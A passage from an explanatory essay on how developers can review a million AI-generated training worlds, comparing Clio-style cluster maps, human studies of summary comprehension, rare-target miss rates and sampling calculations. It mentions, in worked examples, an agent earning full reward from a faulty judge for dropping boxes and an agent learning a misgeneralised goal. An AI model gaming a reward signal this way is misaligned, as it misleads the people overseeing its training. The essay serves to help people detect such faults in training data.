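The last loss occurs when the map leaves out a summary that the model has already written. Clio discards clusters with too few conversations or user accounts, and a model removes any summaries that contain private information. The prompts also tell the describing model to leave out names and other proper nouns. These measures all protect privacy, and Anthropic already drops the minimum sizes and the removal step when it uses Clio to investigate abuse. Worlds generated from invented prompts have no users to protect, so their developers could drop all of the measures, although worlds expanded from real office records might still need some. Dropping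 the minimum size could matter a great deal, because a minimum of 500 episodes per cluster would remove the 300 warehouse episodes from the map.

Even without a minimum cluster size, a small group may not get its own cluster. Anthropic keeps Clio's number of clusters secret because knowing it could help people estimate how much coordinated abuse they could commit before it was likely to form a distinct cluster.

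### How Tamkin and colleagues tested Clio

Tamkin and colleagues checked Clio's steps by hand. They judged 96% of 200 descriptions accurate. The main failure was that descriptions of long conversations on several topics sometimes left out part of what the user had asked for. They then reviewed 5,904 conversations in 183 clusters. On average, 3% of the conversations in a cluster didn't clearly belong there. Cluster titles were accurate for 99% of clusters of ordinary conversations and 96% of clusters of conversations that safety tools had flagged.

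The researchers also tested the whole procedure on 19,476 artificial conversations that Claude wrote on 20 known topics, in 15 languages. Clio described and clustered the conversations without seeing the list of topics, and a model then matched each cluster to one of the 20. This put 94% of the conversations under the right topic, compared with 5% for random guessing. On a second set of 19,488 conversations about 18 concerning topics, such as drug manufacturing, 84% were under the right topic. They attribute the drop partly to Claude's evasiveness about such material and partly to overlap between the topics.

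This is good evidence that a map can show what a collection of conversations is mostly about, which a designer needs to check the overall mixture, but it is weak evidence about rare hazards. Each topic made up about 5% of the collection and was the main subject of its conversations. A fault in 0.05% of that collection would affect about 10 conversations, and the map could miss all of them without changing the 94% accuracy, because a door episode filed under "office errands" counts as correct. Door episodes are also far rarer than Clio's ordinary mistakes. At a 3% error rate, a cluster of 2,000 episodes would contain 60 misplaced ones and one door episode. The tests also started from text, so they didn't include the step from video to description, which looks like the weakest step for generated worlds.

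Clio has also found real problems, including a large cluster of conversations in which many accounts asked for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke Anthropic's rules, but the pattern led investigators to a coordinated network, which they banned. Someone reading the conversations one at a time could easily have missed it. The box fault is also clearer across many cases, since one dropped box could be an accident but 300 with full reward could not. But Tamkin and colleagues warn that Clio isn't useful for finding rare behavior, such as a single case of extreme misuse, and can't prove that a behavior is absent.

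### Choosing the question

The question put to the describing model affects every later step, because k-means groups the episodes by the model's answers. If the question is "What is the setting?", the model might describe a warehouse episode as "a brightly lit warehouse with metal shelves", which places it with other warehouse episodes. If the question is "How did the agent earn its reward?", the model might write "The agent received full marks after letting the box fall beside the shelf", which places the same episode with others where the agent scored in strange ways.

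Whether a hazard is concentrated or diffuse therefore depends partly on the question. The misplaced rewards are spread over all 500 clusters when k-means groups episodes by setting. If the descriptions mention rewards that don't fit what happened, the same episodes could form a few clusters of their own. For the invented run, three questions could bring out the following:

| Fault | "What is the setting?" | "How did the agent earn its reward?" | "Did anything impossible happen?" |
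|---|---|---|---|
| No night scenes | Only if the reader thinks to look for night | No | No |
| Dropped boxes | No | Yes, if the descriptions mention the drop | No |
| Backing through doors | No | Perhaps, if passing through the door earned the reward | Perhaps, among many other glitches |
| Misplaced rewards | No | Yes, if the descriptions mention the mismatch | No |

The describing model has to see the score to answer the question about reward, and the score may mislead it. Yadav and colleagues cite earlier work in which a model that checked results accepted most failures when the log recorded a success. A model that sees a score of 100 might write that the agent delivered the box. It seems safer to have one model judge from the video alone whether the agent succeeded, then compare its verdicts with the rewards in each cluster. The warehouse cluster would stand out because it would have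 full rewards but few successes, unless this model made the same mistake as the original judge.

Tamkin and colleagues had Claude rate how concerning each conversation was, then looked for clusters where its ratings disagreed with Anthropic's safety classifiers. They found that the classifiers often failed to flag translations of sexually explicit material.

Asking whether anything impossible happened is of limited use, because in generated video the answer is usually yes. Zhang and colleagues had experts examine clips from five leading video generators, in scenes chosen for their physical interactions. The experts found at least one glitch in 83.3% of the third-person clips and 93.5% of the first-person ones. At those rates, even a perfectly accurate describing model would produce hundreds of thousands of reports in the invented run, only 500 of them about the door. A designer could narrow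 the question to impossible events that helped the agent, since training would reinforce those.

Each question also produces a separate map. Reading three maps of 500 summaries would take 25 hours, as long as watching one episode from every cluster.

None of these questions directly reveals that night scenes are missing, because no single episode contains the fault. A designer reading about settings would go through 500 summaries of streets, offices and warehouses and would have to think of night unprompted. Having the model record the time of day in each episode and a program count the answers would help, but someone must first decide to count it. A list of the conditions in which the agent will work could suggest what to count. Even then, if the model mistakes 1% of the episodes for night scenes, perhaps because they take place in dim warehouses, the count will show 10,000 night scenes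 in a collection that has none. The designer would have to open a few of them to discover the mistake.

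## How well people understand a collection from its summaries

Even when a hazard appears in a summary, the designer has to notice it among 499 other summaries and draw the right conclusion. Nobody seems to have published a study that tested what people learn from reading summaries of generated worlds. The closest evidence comes from experiments with grouped documents and photographs. These suggest that people can learn roughly what a collection contains from its clusters but are less reliable at identifying what is wrong with it.

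### Knowing what is there and finding it

Scatter/Gather, a browser from Xerox's research center in Palo Alto, was an early map of a document collection. It divided the collection into ten clusters and showed the most frequent topical words and the three most typical titles in each. Users picked the clusters that looked promising, and the program divided their contents into ten new clusters, repeating the process until users reached single documents.

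In *Scatter/Gather Browsing Communicates the Topic Structure of a Very Large Text Collection* (1996), Pirolli, Schank and colleagues tested Scatter/Gather with 16 adults, most of them graduate students. Each person searched 2.2 gigabytes of text for documents on six topics. Half the participants used Scatter/Gather and half used an ordinary word search.

The people with the word search saved an average of 10.4 relevant documents per topic, compared with 5.4 for the Scatter/Gather users, who took at least twice as long. In 13 of their 48 attempts, the Scatter/Gather users saved nothing. Neither group came close to finding everything. On the hardest topics, experts had identified an average of 46 relevant documents, and participants saved about 3 of them.

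The researchers also asked everyone to draw a tree of the topics in the collection, and the Scatter/Gather users did better. Their trees had more main branches, and 52% of their topics were general, such as law, compared with 31% for the word searchers. Any two of their trees shared about 10% of their topics, compared with about 5% for the word searchers' trees. The Scatter/Gather users also thought of more new search terms when the researchers gave them further topics.

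This result supports using a map to check the overall mixture, but suggests that a map is a poor way to find particular episodes. However, the people using word search knew what they were looking for, which a designer often doesn't, so the experiment doesn't show that searching beats a map for finding hazards that nobody has named.

The evidence about understanding is also weaker than it looks. The Scatter/Gather users spent more time with the collection, and half of them had to label the clusters as they went, which gave them extra practice. Overlap between the trees measures whether people agree, but people can agree and still be wrong about the collection. Pirolli and colleagues did ask some users to estimate how many relevant documents each cluster held. The estimates rose and fell with the expected numbers, but the researchers calculated those from other searches because finding the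 true numbers wasn't feasible.

### Summaries that read well

In *Reading Tea Leaves*, Chang, Boyd-Graber and colleagues (2009) introduced a simple test of whether a group of words means anything to people. They studied topic models, statistical programs that find sets of words that tend to occur together and treat each set as a topic. Participants saw a topic's five most probable words plus an intruder from another topic, and had to pick out the intruder. This is easy when the five words belong together, as when "apple" appears in a list of animals. Participants also read the title and opening sentences of an article and chose which of four topics didn't belong to it.

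The researchers ran three kinds of topic model on 8,447 *New York Times* articles and 10,000 Wikipedia articles, with 50, 100 or 150 topics, and eight online workers did each task. The kind of model that was generally best at predicting the words in unseen articles produced the topics that made the least sense to people. One topic contained "committee", "legislation", "proposal", "republican" and "taxis", and 87.5% of participants mistook "taxis" for the intruder, the word added from outside the topic. Finer topics also tended to be less useful to people than broad ones.

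A developer therefore shouldn't choose the number of clusters by a statistical measure alone. If the invented run had 6,700 small clusters, their summaries might be harder to tell apart. The effect could be smaller for sentences written by a language model than for lists of words. Picking out an intruder also shows only that a topic is coherent, not that the reader has learned anything about the collection.

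Li, Calvo-Bartolomé and colleagues (2025) tested learning more directly in *Large Language Models Struggle to Describe the Haystack without Human Help*, using summaries much like those on a map. They gave 120 people questions that required combining several documents, such as what the US government does about water contamination. Participants answered first from their own knowledge, then again with one of four tools. One, an older topic model, produced keywords. TopicGPT and LLooM used a language model to write topic descriptions. With BASS, users read selected documents and named the topics themselves, choosing from a language model's suggestions or writing their own.

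Half the participants worked with summaries of bills from the US Congress, and the other half with summaries of 2,000 science fiction stories that a language model had generated from 16 themes. Of the collections in these studies, the stories are the most similar to a set of generated worlds, because a model wrote them and the researchers knew which themes they had used.

People's answers moved closer to the reference answers with every tool, and there were few clear differences between the tools on an automatic score. Annotators who compared answers side by side preferred those from BASS users on both collections. On the bills, written descriptions also led to better answers than keywords did. On the science fiction, TopicGPT reduced 2,000 stories to one broad topic, "Science and Technology", with three subtopics, and its users' answers fell in the ranking. A map of training worlds could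 fail in the same way if its summaries were all as broad as "the agent completes a task indoors".

The researchers also asked GPT-4 to guess the topics of each collection without seeing any documents. More than 95% of its topics for the bills matched the official categories, while none of its topics for the science fiction matched the real themes. So when the material is familiar, a sensible list of topics is weak evidence that the model took it from the documents. A model could write a plausible summary of a warehouse cluster from general knowledge and miss what is unusual about that cluster.

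Some of the learning was shallow too. On the bills, 13% of TopicGPT's users and 5% of LLooM's copied the tool's descriptions word for word into their answers. Copying made the answers more alike, which raised the consistency score. The same could happen if two designers read the same map and repeated its wording when describing the training run.

Everyone also had a search bar in the second round, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from the topics. Newer language models would probably write better descriptions than the ones in this study. However, the participants worked for about an hour, while a designer would need a full day to read 500 summaries, and none of these experiments tested how much people notice in the eighth hour of reading.

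The success of BASS suggests that designers might learn more if they opened some episodes and named the clusters themselves. Users of BASS had to label about 50 documents, and some found the work overwhelming or didn't know when to stop. They accepted 93% of the suggested topics for the bills and 62% for the science fiction. The rate for the bills may be higher because the suggestions were good, or because users had stopped thinking about them.

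### From a cluster to a belief about what is wrong

To oversee training, a designer has to identify faults, such as "the reward is wrong in warehouses", as well as describe clusters. *Where Does My Model Underperform?* (Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues, 2023) tested whether people form correct beliefs about such faults. The researchers trained a model to detect objects in photos, then used two algorithms, Domino and PlaneSpot, to find groups of similar-looking photos on which the model often failed. For comparison, they also made groups of randomly chosen failures.

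The participants were 15 computer science students with some machine learning experience. Each looked at 12 sets of 20 photos, with the model's mistakes outlined in red, and wrote down what kind of photo the model had trouble with. All three people who saw one of the sets wrote that the model did badly on broccoli on pizza.

The researchers then checked these hypotheses. They looked for other photos that fit each description and calculated

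gap = accuracy on all photos of the object − accuracy on photos that fit the description

They counted a hypothesis as correct if the gap was more than 20 percentage points, and found enough photos to check 136 of the 180 hypotheses. Of those they checked, 73% of the hypotheses based on Domino clusters were correct, compared with 49% for PlaneSpot and 35% for random failures. Only the difference between Domino and the random failures was statistically significant. So clusters can help people find what is wrong, and the choice of algorithm matters. But even with Domino, more than a quarter of the hypotheses were wrong.

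Descriptions that fit the photos on the screen well were no more likely to be correct. When a description fit at least 15 of the 20 photos, the hypothesis was correct 60% of the time, compared with 61% for the two algorithms overall. Johnson and colleagues suggest that this is because the algorithms look for failures. An algorithm can select the few broccoli-on-pizza photos that the model got wrong and leave out the many that it got right.

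The warehouse fault could mislead a designer in the same way. Suppose the invented run contains 30,000 warehouse episodes, and the 300 (1%) in which the agent drops a box form one cluster. Every episode in that cluster has a wrong reward, so the designer might conclude that warehouse worlds are broken and delete them all. That would remove the fault, but it would also throw away 29,700 episodes without a dropped box. It would be more useful to conclude that the judge gives full marks for dropped boxes, but to learn this the designer would have to compare the cluster with other warehouse episodes.

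People also disagreed about what they saw. Three participants looked at each cluster. All three gave the same explanation for only 25% of the clusters, and they gave three different explanations for 30%. Written summaries would probably make readers agree more, since everyone would start from the same sentence, but that wouldn't help if the sentence was misleading. Johnson and colleagues see some value in disagreement because a team can discuss and test the competing explanations.

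Research since then has mostly measured other things. *CB-SLICE* (2026) scores clusters of errors automatically, by whether the cases in each share a known cause. In *HiBug2* (2025), all four practitioners preferred the new tool to an older one, but the study didn't check what they had learned from it. *Investigating Notable Metadata Practices in PyPI Libraries* (2026) had people judge topics that a language model had drawn from survey answers. They found most of the topics interpretable and relevant, but the method kept no record of which answers led to which topic, so nobody could check the topics against the answers.

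*Beyond the GUI Paradigm* (2026) grouped material closer to training episodes, namely AI agents' failed attempts at tasks on Android phones. A language model and human annotators assigned the same broad type of failure to 56 of 60 attempts. This agreement suggests the labels are accurate, but nobody tested whether someone who read only the groups would understand why the agents failed.

A procedure in *ProxAnn* (2025) could be adapted to test how well people understand a collection from its summaries. In the procedure, a person looks at sample documents and keywords from a cluster, decides what the cluster is about, and then judges how well further documents fit. A designer could read a summary, predict what happens in episodes they haven't seen, and then watch a few to check the prediction.

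### The case that maps create an illusion of understanding

A map might also make designers feel that they understand a collection better than they do. The psychologists Rozenblit and Keil described a general form of this mistake in 2002 and called it the illusion of explanatory depth. *Understanding, fast and shallow* recounts their experiment, in which people rated how well they understood the workings of 48 items, such as zippers and can openers. Participants rated their understanding lower after writing step-by-step explanations of four of the items. Körner, Schütz and Petersen (2024), in *It doesn’t matter if you are in charge of the trees*, found the illusion again in three studies with 607 people.

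This overconfidence applies to only part of what a designer learns from a map. Rozenblit and Keil found that people overestimate their grasp of mechanisms more than their knowledge of facts, stories or procedures. The number of warehouse episodes is a fact, but how the agent earned its reward in them, and whether it could have earned the same reward by cheating, are questions about mechanism. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* suggests that people confuse knowing how to operate a device with knowing how its parts work together. A designer who knows what the agents in a cluster were doing may similarly feel that they know why the reward went up. Asking the designer to write out the explanation before approving the run might weaken this feeling, as it did when people were asked to explain how zippers work.

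Some evidence suggests that AI explanations have a similar effect. According to *Irresponsible Counselors* (2026), Chromik and colleagues found that people who had read explanations of an AI system felt they understood it, but predicted its decisions poorly in new cases. *Human-AI Interactions and the Psychological Triad* (2025) reports that Etkin and colleagues found skilled readers understood a text less accurately from an AI summary than from the original. But a designer with a million episodes can't read them all instead of relying on summaries.

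Messeri and Crockett (2024), in *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research*, extend the argument to scientists who rely on AI tools. They cite experiments in which people claimed to understand a phenomenon better after learning that scientists understood it, and others in which people mistook what they could look up online for what they knew. They also note that people like explanations that are simple, broad and quantitative, and that such explanations can make people feel they understand something when they don't. A map, with its short summaries and exact counts, has all three qualities.

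They add two illusions that could affect whole research fields. In the illusion of exploratory breadth, scientists believe they are considering every testable hypothesis, but they are considering only those that suit their AI tools. In the illusion of objectivity, they believe that a tool has no point of view or that it represents every point of view. A map of the training run grouped by setting may seem neutral, but someone chose to ask about settings and could have asked about rewards instead.

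Messeri and Crockett's article is an argument about science and includes no experiment, and a developer checking training worlds is in a different position from a research field. But the point about breadth seems to me to matter most for maps. A designer who doubts a summary can open some of the episodes it covers, but a gap, such as the missing night scenes, has no episodes to open.

The patterns on a map can also be less meaningful than they appear. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) studied what individual neurons in BERT, an early language model, respond to. For each neuron, they took the ten sentences in a dataset that activated it most strongly and had two annotators look for what the sentences had in common. One neuron seemed to respond to questions about the meaning of songs when the sentences came from a question-and-answer website,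 but to historical events when they came from Wikipedia.

Both annotators found a pattern for 80% of the neurons, but each neuron had on average 2.5 different patterns across four datasets. The researchers also scored sentences along random directions in BERT's vector space, which had no reason to be meaningful. Both annotators found patterns for 82% of those directions, compared with 14% for sentences drawn at random. BERT gives similar sentences similar vectors, so the sentences at the far end of almost any direction will resemble one another. The annotators correctly described what the sentences had in common, but would have been wrong to conclude that this was what the neuron represented.

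Maps avoid part of this problem, since Clio's summaries draw on random members of a cluster, whereas Bolukbasi and colleagues looked only at the most extreme sentences. A summary can therefore describe its cluster fairly, but a designer may still read too much into the cluster. For example, a cluster of dropped boxes in warehouses doesn't show that agents drop boxes only in warehouses. K-means also produces as many clusters as the analyst asks for, whether or not the collection has that many natural groups, and a language model can probably find something to write about each. Since the patterns Bolukbasi and colleagues saw changed with the dataset, it would be risky to assume that a map of the first million episodes still holds after the agent changes.

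Telling designers to be skeptical of summaries may not be enough. In *First Impressions* (2026), people who saw AI summaries alongside user reviews mostly said they trusted the reviews more. But the summaries influenced them more than the reviews did about twice as often as they ranked the summaries higher. Although this study didn't involve clusters, it suggests that designers could sincerely distrust cluster summaries and still rely on them when choosing which worlds to worry about.

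### What maps have in their favor

No experiment has tested whether a map makes these illusions worse than other methods do, so the evidence doesn't show that a designer would be better off without one. Messeri and Crockett acknowledge that several of the illusions are older than AI, and a person who has watched 100 normal episodes out of a million may also feel too sure about the rest.

A map can lead people to questions they hadn't thought to ask, as when Clio's clusters led investigators to the coordinated network of accounts. Scatter/Gather users also thought of extra search terms, which suggests that browsing clusters can improve later searches. Pirolli and colleagues recommended combining the two methods for this reason.

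A map also shows proportions, which nobody can see in a single episode. *Human-AI Collaboration at Scale* (2026) used Clio to study 249,834 conversations with Claude from 17 angles, such as how critical the task was and how much friction arose. It produced 891 clusters, each with a size, a description and counts of its overlap with clusters from other angles. With similar counts for a training run, a designer could compare the share of warehouse episodes that earned full reward without a delivery with the share in offices. A random sample of episodes can also give a rough idea of large proportions, but a sample of a few hundred would probably miss the 300 dropped boxes.

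Finally, a designer can check a map against the episodes behind it. *What Is Wrong with My Model?* (2024) accepts the warning by Johnson and colleagues that clusters of errors can mislead, and treats the clusters as a source of hypotheses. Its tool, SemSlicer, is meant to find every example that fits a hypothesis, including those on which the model did well. In the warehouse case, this would mean collecting all 30,000 warehouse episodes before blaming the setting. Most existing tools look for examples that resemble the ones the user already has, so Johnson and colleagues propose tools that look for examples that contradict the user's belief.

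Even a small check can catch a badly wrong summary. If a designer opens ten randomly chosen members of a cluster and the summary fits all of them, they can be 95% confident that it fits at least 74% of the cluster, because

0.74¹⁰ ≈ 0.05

The same ten episodes are very unlikely to include a fault that affects one episode in 2,000. Opening a few episodes is therefore a good way to check the claims in a summary, but a poor way to find what it leaves out.

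In a more general reply, Heck (2026) argues in *Uncovering Illusions of Understanding* that every explanation of a complex world is incomplete, so incompleteness alone doesn't mean that scientists are under an illusion. They can treat their explanations as provisional and expose the weak ones with tools such as preregistration, in which they commit to a prediction before seeing the data. A designer could do something similar by writing down, before opening a cluster's episodes, what they expect to find and what would change their mind.

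These replies are convincing for designers who do the checking, but much less so for someone who reads 500 summaries in a day and approves the run that evening. Checking ten episodes in every cluster would take 250 hours, so in practice a designer would check the clusters that looked suspicious, judging largely by their summaries.

### Measuring the illusion

The two sides could settle some of this by measuring the illusion:

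illusion = confidence − share found

After finishing a review, the reader estimates what share of the hazards in the collection they found. Subtracting the share they actually found from this estimate shows how well their confidence matches their performance. A positive result means the reader is overconfident, and a negative one means they found more than they thought.

The following figures, which are made up, show how this might work for the four faults in the invented run:

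| Review | Confidence | Share found | Illusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 0% | 10 points |
| Reading the map | 80% | 25% | 55 points |
| Reading the map and opening suspicious clusters | 60% | 50% | 10 points |

In this example, reading the map helps the designer find the dropped boxes, but it increases their confidence far more than their knowledge, which is the false sense of security that Green warned about. Opening some episodes reveals the misplaced rewards and makes the designer less sure of having found everything. A small illusion isn't enough to recommend a method, because a designer who reviews nothing and knows it has the same illusion score as one who has found half the faults. An experiment should therefore also report the share of faults found.

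The experiment's result depends on whether it counts hazards or episodes. In the invented run, a designer who found only the misplaced rewards would have found about 96% of the faulty episodes but just one hazard in four, and would not know about the dropped boxes. Counting episodes would also leave out the missing night scenes.

A reader could inflate the share of hazards found by reporting everything that looks odd, so the experiment should record false alarms and count a hazard as found only if the reader explains it correctly. For example, "Something is wrong in the warehouses" shouldn't earn full credit when the fault is in how the judge scores dropped boxes.

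Chance can also exaggerate the illusion, because readers who happen to do badly on one collection will look especially overconfident even if they would do better on the next. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* notes that this kind of statistical effect explains part of the finding that people with little skill overestimate themselves, although researchers disagree about how much of it. Comparing the average reader of a map with the average reader who used another method would be safer than singling out the worst performers. The researchers running the comparison would also need to know every hazard that counts toward the score, which is easiest if they plant the hazards themselves.

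The study by Johnson and colleagues hints at what such a measurement might find. Participants rated the clusters from both algorithms as easier to describe than random failures, and found descriptions that fit more of the photos. But for PlaneSpot, the increase in correct hypotheses, from 35% to 49%, was too small to rule out chance in a study of this size. The researchers didn't ask participants how confident they were, but if designers take a cluster that is easy to describe as one they have understood, a map could increase their confidence without improving their accuracy.

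## Watching episodes: full review and spot-checks

The most direct way to avoid depending on summaries is to watch the episodes. Someone who watches a warehouse recording sees the box hit the floor, even if a describing model would write only that the agent took it to the shelf. People also seem to judge generated video better than AI models do. In the tests by Zhang and colleagues, untrained viewers told faulty clips from real ones better than any of the models did.

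Watching all million episodes in the invented run would take 50,000 hours, compared with a little over 8 for reading the map. A developer could hire 100 reviewers and finish in about three months, but each would see only 10,000 episodes. If the developer assigned episodes at random, a typical reviewer would see three dropped boxes and five agents backing through doors. Three dropped boxes in three months look like accidents, so someone would have to collect the reports and notice that they match. If each reviewer got whole clusters instead, one person would see all 300 dropped boxes, and this would use the map's clusters without depending on its summaries.

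Full review can still work when reviewers are somewhat careless. If they overlooked 30% of the door episodes, they would still notice 350 of them. A small sample may contain only one door episode, so how often reviewers miss one matters much more.

### How often people miss rare things

People miss things more often when those things are rare. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, had 12 people look for tools in pictures of 3 to 18 objects. People missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, 16% when a tenth did, and 30% when only one in a hundred did, or about 20 of the 2,000 pictures each person viewed. Wolfe and colleagues suggested that people who keep correctly answering "no" stop searching sooner.

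Some of these misses were slips of the hand. In *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, Fleck and Mitroff (2007) ran a similar experiment with 20 people and let half of them press a key to reverse their previous answer. People missed 10% of common tools and 31% of rare ones without the key, and 4% and 10% with it. The difference between 4% and 10% was too small to rule out chance. Many people had apparently seen the tool just as they pressed "no". Reviewers of episodes should therefore be able to change their answers, although someone who spends three minutes on a video is less likely to make this kind of slip than someone who answers every few seconds.

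A hospital experiment suggests that haste isn't the whole explanation. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It*, added 50 mammograms with visible cancers and 50 normal ones to the ordinary work of 14 radiologists over nine months, slowly enough to keep cancers at about 1% of cases. The radiologists missed 30% of the added cancers. When six of them later read all 100 cases in one session, where half showed cancer, they missed 12%. The two settings differed in other ways too, since the radiologists knew that the second was a study. But one would expect that knowledge to make them less careful than they were with apparently real patients, which would raise the miss rate.

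In *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people needed more evidence before they would report one, but they didn't become clearly worse at telling targets from everything else. The shift was larger in experiments where people learned after every answer whether they were right. Reviewers of training worlds rarely get such feedback, so the laboratory figures may overstate the shift for them. The researchers also found signs that journals favored studies with large effects.

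But few of these experiments went below 1%, and the door fault affects 0.05% of episodes. The best evidence at that level comes from a phone game in which players search simulated X-rays of luggage. *The ultra-rare-item effect* (Mitroff and Biggs, 2014) analyzed millions of trials from the game and found that detection rose with the logarithm of an item's frequency. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players found 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Professionals may do better than people playing for fun, but all the players knew which items to look for.

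People also miss rare targets more often than common ones in video, even when the targets are dangerous. Song and Wolfe (2024), in *Highly dangerous road hazards are not immune from the low prevalence effect*, analyzed experiments in which drivers watched dashboard-camera clips and reported whether they would have to act at once to avoid a crash. Even among the most dangerous hazards, people missed at least twice as many when hazards appeared in 4% of clips as when they appeared in 50%. However, the clips lasted only a third of a second, so the drivers had no time to reconsider what they saw.

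A miss rate of 30% therefore seems a reasonable working figure for reviewers of generated worlds, though it may be optimistic. It is hard to reduce. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, list remedies that failed in earlier work, including making people wait before answering and showing them which parts of a picture they hadn't looked at. Experiments with two readers gave mixed results. Mixing in extra pictures with known targets and telling people afterwards where the target was did help. But this mainly improved detection of targets that resembled the planted ones, so planting dropped boxes might do little to help a reviewer notice a faulty door.

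### Looking for one thing and missing another

In all of those experiments, people knew what they were looking for, but designers often don't. People can overlook even large, plainly visible things when they are concentrating on something else, an effect psychologists call inattentional blindness.

*Inattentional blindness in medicine* (Hults, Ding and colleagues, 2024) describes a 2013 experiment in which Drew and colleagues asked 24 radiologists to search five sets of chest scans for lung nodules, which are small abnormal growths. The researchers had inserted a picture of a gorilla, 48 times the size of an average nodule, into the last set. Twenty of the radiologists missed the gorilla, and eye tracking showed that more than half of those 20 had looked straight at it. All 25 people without medical training who took the same test also missed it.

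A later online survey put a gorilla's head into a chest X-ray, and only 34 of 699 anesthesiologists and trainees mentioned it. Some may have seen it and said nothing, because the survey didn't invite comments on the case until the end. A gorilla has no medical meaning, so a radiologist may be right to ignore it. But in another experiment, 50 radiologists looked for lung nodules in scans that also showed a large breast mass and swollen lymph nodes. Thirty-three didn't report the mass, and 15 didn't report the lymph nodes.

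Hults and colleagues warn that many of these studies can't establish why people missed things. When a scan contains two surprises, for example, noticing one may prompt a search for more. *Sensitivity to visual features in inattentional blindness* reports that people who deny having noticed an object can still, as a group, give its location, color and shape, so they may not have missed it entirely. They also tend to say "no" when unsure. A developer might therefore learn more by asking reviewers to write down anything slightly odd than by asking whether they saw a fault.

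The raters who judged SIMA 2's attempts had a narrow task of this sort. A rater checking whether the agent reaches the printer could easily miss it passing through a closed door. People can find much more when they are told what to look for. In one study that Hults and colleagues cite, specialists routinely reading brain scans missed lesions in 21 of 60 patients. Two radiologists told to look for that kind of lesion found at least one in an average of 55.5 of the 60 patients. But reviewers can't be told to look for a hazard that nobody has thought of.

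### What a recording leaves out

Even a perfectly attentive viewer would miss some faults, because a recording shows only one route through a world. For example, a video of a careful delivery that earned 100 points doesn't show whether the judge would also have given 100 points for dropping the box.

A recording also doesn't show why the agent acted as it did. In the game where the coin was always at the right end of the level, an agent that had learned to seek the coin and one that had learned to run right would have produced the same video. Even after watching every training episode, a reviewer could have told them apart only by moving the coin.

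The score isn't in the video either, so reviewers have to see it separately. It could sway them, just as it might sway a describing model, so it is probably safer to ask for their verdict before showing them the score.

Reviewers can get around part of the problem by playing in the generated world themselves. People have already played inside Dreamer 4's world model, and a reviewer who takes control can deliberately test actions such as backing into doors or dropping boxes. Playing is slower than watching, and the reviewer has to think of which actions to test. World models also usually sample their output at random, so a door that holds once may not hold the next time.

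### How many episodes to watch

A developer who can't watch everything can watch a random sample, and a short calculation gives the size it needs. If a share q of the episodes contains a hazard, the chance that one random episode lacks it is 1 − q, and the chance that n of them all lack it is (1 − q)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% gives

(1 − q)ⁿ = 0.05

n = ln 0.05 ÷ ln(1 − q) ≈ 3 ÷ q

The last step works because ln 0.05 is about −2.996 and ln(1 − q) is close to −q when q is small. Statisticians call the result the rule of three. For the door fault, q is 0.0005, so a designer needs about 6,000 random episodes, or 300 hours of watching, for a 95% chance of including at least one case.

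Reviewers can miss a case even when it is in their sample. If they miss 30% of the door episodes they watch, q falls to 0.00035, and the designer needs about 8,560 episodes, or 428 hours. If they noticed only 27%, as players did when searching luggage for the rarest items, the designer would need about 22,200 episodes, or 1,110 hours.

Watching the same episodes twice is a poor way to make up for misses. *Error-prone states in visual search* (Wolfe and Choi, 2025) cites evidence that misses in a simple letter search are largely random, so missing a target once is only a weak predictor of missing it again. If misses in episode review are also random, a second viewing would cut the miss rate from 30% to 9%. But a reviewer who watched 1,000 different episodes would catch 0.35 door episodes on average, compared with 0.23 for one who spent the same time watching 500 episodes twice.

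Playing the worlds could be much more efficient in this case. Suppose, as before, that 10,000 of the million worlds contain the faulty door and the agent backs into it in only 5% of them. A reviewer who tries backing into doors would find the fault in 1 of every 100 worlds, so playing 300 worlds would give a 95% chance of finding it. At ten minutes a world, this takes 50 hours, compared with 300 hours for watching episodes.

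By the rule of three, a designer who finds no case of something in n random episodes can be 95% confident that it occurs in less than 3/n of the collection. For example, a designer who watches 500 random episodes and sees no night scene can conclude with the same confidence that less than 0.6% of the episodes in the training run contain one. This is one of the few ways to get evidence about a gap, but it works only if the designer thinks to check for night scenes.

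A designer could watch about 167 random episodes in the 500 minutes it takes to read the map. Those episodes would have a 5% chance of including a dropped box, an 8% chance of including a door episode and a 97% chance of including a misplaced reward. Under the earlier assumptions, the door fault has about a 1 in 7 chance of appearing in the 500 summaries, so neither method is likely to reveal it in a day. Reading the map is far more likely to reveal the dropped boxes, provided that the descriptions mention them. A reviewer who compares each score with the video is far more likely to find the misplaced rewards by watching episodes.

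### One episode from each cluster

A stratified spot-check of one episode per cluster takes 25 hours, the same as watching 500 episodes drawn at random from the whole collection. The table gives the chance that each sample includes at least one case and the number of random episodes needed for a 95% chance.

| Fault | 500 random episodes | One from each of 500 clusters | Random episodes for a 95% chance |
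|---|---|---|---|
| No night scenes | No case to find | No case to find | – |
| Dropped boxes | 14% | 100% | 10,000 |
| Backing through doors | 22% | About 22% | 6,000 |
| Misplaced rewards | Over 99% | Over 99% | 150 |

Clusters help sampling only when they separate hazardous episodes from the rest. The dropped boxes make up a whole cluster, so any episode from that cluster contains one. Random sampling would need 500 hours to come close to that certainty. Clusters make almost no difference for the door fault, because one episode in 2,000 is faulty in a cluster of average size, the same share as in the whole collection. The chance of finding the fault is slightly higher if cluster sizes vary, because a single door episode is easier to hit in a small cluster.

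Even the 100% is only the chance that the sample includes a case, and the reviewer may still miss it. A reviewer who misses 30% of the faults in the episodes they watch would overlook the dropped box 3 times in 10. Since every episode in that cluster has the fault, watching a second one would reduce this to about 1 in 11, but a second check in every cluster takes another 25 hours. The misplaced rewards are also harder to notice than the table suggests. About 10 of the 500 episodes would have the wrong reward, but if half of all attempts succeed, roughly half of those rewards would match the video by chance.

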